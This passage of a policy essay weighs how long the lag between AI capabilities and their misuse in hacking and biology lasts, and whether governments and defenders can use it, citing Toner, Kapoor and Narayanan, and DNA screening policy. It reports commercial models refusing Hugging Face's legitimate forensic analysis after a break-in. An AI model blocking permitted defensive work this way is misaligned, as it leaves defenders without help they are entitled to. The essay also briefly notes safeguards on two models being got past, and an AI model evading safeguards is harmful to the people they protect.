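Nobody has publicly linked a mass-casualty biological attack to AI, but this doesn't show that the diffusion lag is long. The lag hasn't ended, and it has lasted less than two years even if counted from o3's virology result. That result only showed that the model could answer questions. Nobody has shown a beginner making a weapon with AI under any conditions, so the lag for that capability may not have begun.

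Years without an attack are weak evidence about how likely one is when attacks are rare. If an attack has the same chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of two quiet years | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% |
| 30% | 49% | 3% |

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance is 1% or 10%. After two years without an event, the analyst should still give the 10% figure a 45% probability. It would take 31 such years to bring that down to 5%.

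The absence of known attacks is evidence against the most alarming claims. If 100 people a year were trying and AI gave each of them a 5% chance of success, the odds against two years without an attack would be more than 28,000 to 1. Either far fewer people are trying or their chances are far lower. Even this inference is tentative, because someone who began learning in 2025 might not have finished, and failed attempts could easily go unnoticed.

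Better evidence would come from events more common than attacks, such as blocked requests, arrests and new laboratory trials. Forecasters can use such trials to update their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought that much of what prevents an outbreak is unrelated to laboratory skill.

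### Compared with hacking

Hackers can cheaply repeat an attempt until a machine confirms that it worked, but a single biological attempt can take a person weeks. Biology also attracts fewer attackers. Under the break-even rule, a criminal gang has no reason to start an epidemic that it can't sell or stop, so the remaining attackers are mainly states and people who want mass harm for its own sake.

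But the possible harm is much larger, so a low probability is less reassuring. An attack that would kill a million people and has a 1% chance of happening each year would kill 10,000 people a year on average, yet about nine in ten decades would pass without one. Defenders against epidemics may have to act before they have any record to learn from, unlike defenders of computer networks, who can learn from many small failures.

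Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, list materials, specialised equipment and know-how as steps towards a biological attack where governments can intervene without restricting AI, for example by tracking access to dangerous materials or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such controls work whether or not the attacker has a model. They also keep the deployment cost from falling below a certain level, as guarding uranium does for nuclear weapons. Laboratory automation could weaken this protection if it lets AI agents do the bench work, though the machines' owners could then check what people ask for.

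Physical controls are least effective against people who already work in well-equipped laboratories. These insiders have passed the checks, know the techniques and have a reason to be there at night. Unlike the beginners in the trial, they may mainly lack advice.

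## Whether the delay gives governments and defenders time

A delay before misuse helps only if someone uses it to prepare. Toner calls this preparation time the "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly forecast that AI will have a particular dangerous capability, and it ends when that capability becomes widely available.

### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer can be longer or shorter than the diffusion lag, because a forecast can come before or after the first demonstration, and wide availability can come before or after the first real misuse. Its length is the availability lag plus any warning time before the demonstration, or minus any delay in recognizing the danger afterward. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after five months. If forecasters saw the capability coming six months before the demonstration, the buffer is eleven months. If defenders took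 two months after the demonstration to accept that the danger was real, the buffer is three months.

In biology, the buffer began before the diffusion lag. Toner judged in 2025 that people could already foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's February 2025 safety report on its Deep Research tool. The report described OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. The diffusion lag for that capability may not have started, but the protection from keeping models private may already be gone. If open models trail closed ones by about seven months, then since autumn 2025 anyone has been able to download a model roughly as good as the closed models of that February. Any time that remains comes from the skill, materials and equipment an attacker still needs.

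The NCSC judged that fully automated advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. This was a poor forecast, and anyone who relied on it had no time to prepare for agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can postpone its end by keeping the most capable models private for a while, or they can start it earlier by forecasting better, for example by running trials of how much a model helps beginners. But the further ahead forecasters look, the more often they will be wrong, and the more money defenders will spend on dangers that never arrive.

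### How much delay is worth buying

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang propose restricting access. They want governments to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers to guard model weights against theft, and safeguards to stop models from helping with attacks. They argue that society needs several lines of defence because terrorists using AI could do harm on an unprecedented scale.

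*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) makes the best general case for this approach. Restricting a capability makes most sense when later defences are weak, the harm is large, and the restriction can target the misuse without blocking much else. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because they are very hard to defend against and missile defences may make a confrontation more likely. The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, because software owners can fix flaws and restore files from backups, but nobody can recall a biological virus that is already spreading.

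Toner replies that such restrictions can't last, because the cost of matching a fixed capability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Chip controls might limit who can build the huge computing clusters that train frontier models, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. The number of developers is also growing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

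Controls also work badly on things that people can copy. Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) points out that export controls have fared far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, controls can still work only at the right chokepoints, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

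The United States tried a restriction of this kind in June 2026. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, after someone reported a way around their safeguards, according to a review by the policy group Aspen Digital. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). When the department lifted the ban, Anthropic published tests of the same technique on less capable models from other companies, which raised doubts about whether the ban had denied attackers anything, though it had certainly denied the models to defenders.

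Toner would accept a shorter delay and use it to build defences. In cybersecurity, that means helping power and water companies rework their security, building the best models into defensive software before attackers get equivalent ones, and planning how to recover from a major attack. In biology, it means screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

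Toner concedes that this may not be enough, because the buffer could be too short, several dangers could arrive at once, or infrastructure companies could be very hard to change. Bernardi and colleagues, who also favour adaptation, give the fall in British pedestrian accidents and smoking as examples of societies adjusting to a danger. Both took decades, so they show that adaptation can work but are poor evidence that it can work within months.

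Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect even less from restriction, a few months at most, because attackers can skip the slow steps of lawful adoption and open models are only months behind. Restriction also fails all at once, so if a breakthrough made models much cheaper to train, a country that had relied on it would face the danger without having built other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

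Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is the history of fuzzers. These programs have long been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone could download them, yet they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. The comparison is weaker for today's models, because a skilled person still has to turn the crash a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas a model like GLM-5.3 can both find the crash and build the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that internet worms briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended now.

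They want a higher standard of justification for restrictions that come before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of criminals, or bypass normal lawmaking. That is sensible for hacking, where many small attacks usually come before a very large one and provide evidence. In biology, the first clear evidence of harm could be a pandemic, and a government that waited for that evidence would act too late, though their standard doesn't rule out acting earlier.

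Sytsma treats the question as one of enforcement costs, which rise as a capability gets cheaper and more actors want it. Controls such as export rules therefore give governments and defenders limited time, but in Sytsma's model they fail only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

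The time a government gains depends on how fast its monitoring costs grow with the number of actors. Suppose 100 actors want a capability that a government denies them, and the government's monitoring budget is ten times what it costs to watch them. The price of the capability falls tenfold a year, and the number of such actors doubles whenever the price halves. If the cost of watching them rises in proportion to their number, the budget runs out in one year, and doubling it adds less than four months. If watching 100 times as many actors costs only ten times as much, the budget lasts two years, and doubling it adds about seven months.

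Sytsma proposes using the delay to protect the other inputs needed to turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models become common. This advice applies better to biological misuse than to hacking.

Toner, Sytsma, and Kapoor and Narayanan all agree that there is some delay. Even Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give defenders more time. They disagree about how much a few extra months are worth, which depends on what defenders can get done in that time.

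### What defenders did with five months

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to it. On 14 August, Z.ai announced the similarly capable GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, defenders had about 143 days between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

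Governments and defenders may have had less time to prepare for misuse that involves only finding flaws. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos built a harness around Claude models that were already generally available and reproduced findings from Mythos Preview. An attacker could have done the same in April.

By 22 May, Glasswing's partner companies had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software, hundreds of them serious. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers:

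| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as genuine and serious | 1,587 |
| Disclosed to the projects' maintainers | About 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Maintainers had fixed 75 flaws in 45 days. At that rate, fixing the other 455 disclosed flaws would take nine more months, until well after GLM-5.3's release. This estimate is pessimistic because many maintainers had probably only just received their reports, but it leaves out about a thousand confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying data.

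Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April, or about 14 a day, compared with fewer than two a day across the open-source projects. It credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws for a single release, Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity. Pesoli and colleagues explain that Mozilla had connected the model to its existing system for generating tests, removing duplicate reports, checking patches and preparing releases. They argue that as finding flaws gets cheaper, people to review and ship the fixes become the scarce resource.

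Even Mozilla's users were exposed from when each fix was published until it was delivered, a gap that Ament and colleagues exploited with GLM-5.3. A large batch of fixes makes software safer once users install it, but until then it shows attackers where the flaws are.

Many organisations take weeks to install fixes. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities rose from 32 days to 43. On average, attackers now exploit a flaw less than a day after its disclosure, according to the Zero Day Clock dashboard. Early access can't close that gap unless organisations also install fixes faster.

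Defenders found the PHP flaws of October 2026 before attackers did. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found two critical flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but news of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites while they patched, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

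Lambert read the October flaws, which also included one in the software-development platform GitLab, as signs of a system under strain but working. That is a reasonable reading of the PHP case, where early discovery and emergency measures prevented the worst. But website owners had only days to react, and the result depended on defenders being willing to take large sites partly offline, which is harder for a hospital to do.

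### How fast governments moved

Governments generally took longer than Mozilla. The table counts from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

| Date | What happened | Days after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2026 | A US executive order sets up voluntary sharing of new frontier models with the government, up to 30 days before release | 56 |
| 14 July | The US government announces Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | 98 |
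| 2 August | The European Commission gains power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | 117 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 175 |
| 31 December | Deadline for six companies to form safety teams and hire outside auditors | 268 |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum standards for companies' internal controls | 299 |

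The EU's powers arrived before GLM-5.3 only because work on them had started years earlier. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A process that takes over five years can't be completed within a five-month buffer, but a law already in place can be used in that time if its powers are broad enough to cover a danger its drafters didn't foresee. Even these powers can't remove a model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

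The White House accord came less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, but a month after GLM-5.3 was released. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists six companies bound by the deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, isn't one of them, so the accord does nothing about the open model that did most to end this buffer. The accord may help more with the next buffer, since American companies are likely to be the first to show new dangerous capabilities and could warn others sooner.

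The American measures that dealt directly with defence came earlier, but their effect is hard to judge. Aspen Digital noted in the summer that the government had not explained how Gold Eagle would check and prioritise fixes or help organisations that could not afford to make them. Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July would let officials restrict a dangerous model or order its developer to slow it down or shut it off. Such orders would work on closed models but do little about downloaded copies.

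### Screening orders for DNA

Defenders against biological attacks have more time, and the United States has used some of it badly. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Toner recommends stronger screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan.

President Biden's executive order on AI called for screening rules in October 2023. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that would have required scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and in May ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a replacement. American policy on screening had therefore weakened in the first six months after OpenAI's warning about novices.

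Many of the largest DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily well before these rules, so the gap is smaller than it appears from the policy history. A binding rule is still meant to cover the companies that choose not to join a voluntary system.

DNA screening is a good example of the enforcement Sytsma recommends. A government has to inspect the companies that sell DNA, and their number doesn't rise just because AI becomes cheaper and more people want to misuse it. Watching everyone who has a capable model would be far more difficult. Screening could therefore remain useful for years after the models are widely available, but only if the rules cover nearly all the suppliers.

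### How to use the time, and how to waste it

Staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model step by step, is the most direct way to create time. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) analyses when a developer should withhold a model, give some users access first or release it immediately. Delay keeps a useful tool from everyone else, so the best period of exclusive access may be short. When AI makes searching for flaws more productive for everyone, staged access becomes the best choice in more cases, but the exclusive period need not be longer.

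Z.ai's two-week pause shows that open-weight developers can also stage a release. It added about 11% to the time defenders had after Mythos Preview, but it was much shorter than the 43 days a typical organisation takes to resolve a known flaw, according to US government figures. Z.ai used the pause to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, which Fasano and colleagues later got past with simple methods. A pause that gave defenders early access to the model might have achieved more.

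Early access only helps people who can act on what the model finds. Aspen Digital warned that a programme produces "noise without signal" if it distributes models to defenders without helping them check the output. Paying maintainers to review and fix flaws is probably the best use of extra money for open-source software, because the 22 May figures show that fixes already lagged far behind discoveries. Kapoor and Narayanan also want more rewards for people who report flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and utilities. Google paid more than $17 million in such rewards in 2025, but few hospitals could afford even a small reward programme.

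Safeguards can slow defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, commercial frontier models refused requests for forensic analysis because their guardrails classified the work as an attack. Hugging Face had to use an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Developers can reduce this problem by verifying defenders before an emergency, since applying for special access during one may take too long.

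Defenders can also waste the delay by treating the high cost of using a dangerous capability as a reason to wait. Waiting does have some merit, because defence gets cheaper too. Scanning code for flaws, for example, may cost a tenth as much next year. Some expensive capabilities may also never become cheap enough for criminals to use, and money spent too early on the wrong defence is lost.

However, defenders still need time to prepare, even as models get cheaper. A water company may need years to replace old control equipment, and a government needs time to pass a law. Suppose an attack costs 100 times what most criminals can afford and defenders need 18 months to prepare. If the cost falls fourfold a year, defenders can wait 22 months before starting. If it falls tenfold a year, they can wait six months. If it falls 50-fold a year, they should have started four months ago. Since nobody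 knows which rate will apply, and the cost could suddenly drop faster than in any of these cases, waiting makes sense only when the preparation is quick or the attack is still very far from affordable.

High cost also gives no protection against states, which can already afford to use these capabilities. An electricity company that mainly fears a foreign government should assume that its time to prepare ends when that government gets access to the capability, even if it stays too expensive for any criminal for years.

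### Who has enough time

The argument from cost assumes that defenders can use the delay to prepare. In hacking, large software makers with paid security staff can do this even when the delay is only a month or two. Mozilla, for example, fixed hundreds of flaws in one month. Volunteer-run projects, at their pace in the spring of 2026, would have needed closer to a year, so a five-month delay isn't enough for them without outside help.

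A longer buffer alone may not help schools, hospitals and small agencies much. They mostly lack staff and money, and an extra three months would give them neither. The AI-assisted attacks in Britain in the autumn of 2026 used weaknesses that the owners could have fixed at any time. On 22 June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had told company boards to act within months.

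A delay of five or six months gives governments time to agree on voluntary commitments, hand out tools and share warnings, but not to write a major law. For that, they need a delay of several years, or they have to start before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

The assumption that the delay gives governments and defenders time could hold best in biology, because the need for physical inputs may delay attackers for years after the models are freely available. Two years would be enough for a government to make every DNA supplier in its country screen orders. Developing a vaccine that works against many viruses would take much longer, and a pandemic could begin before it was ready.
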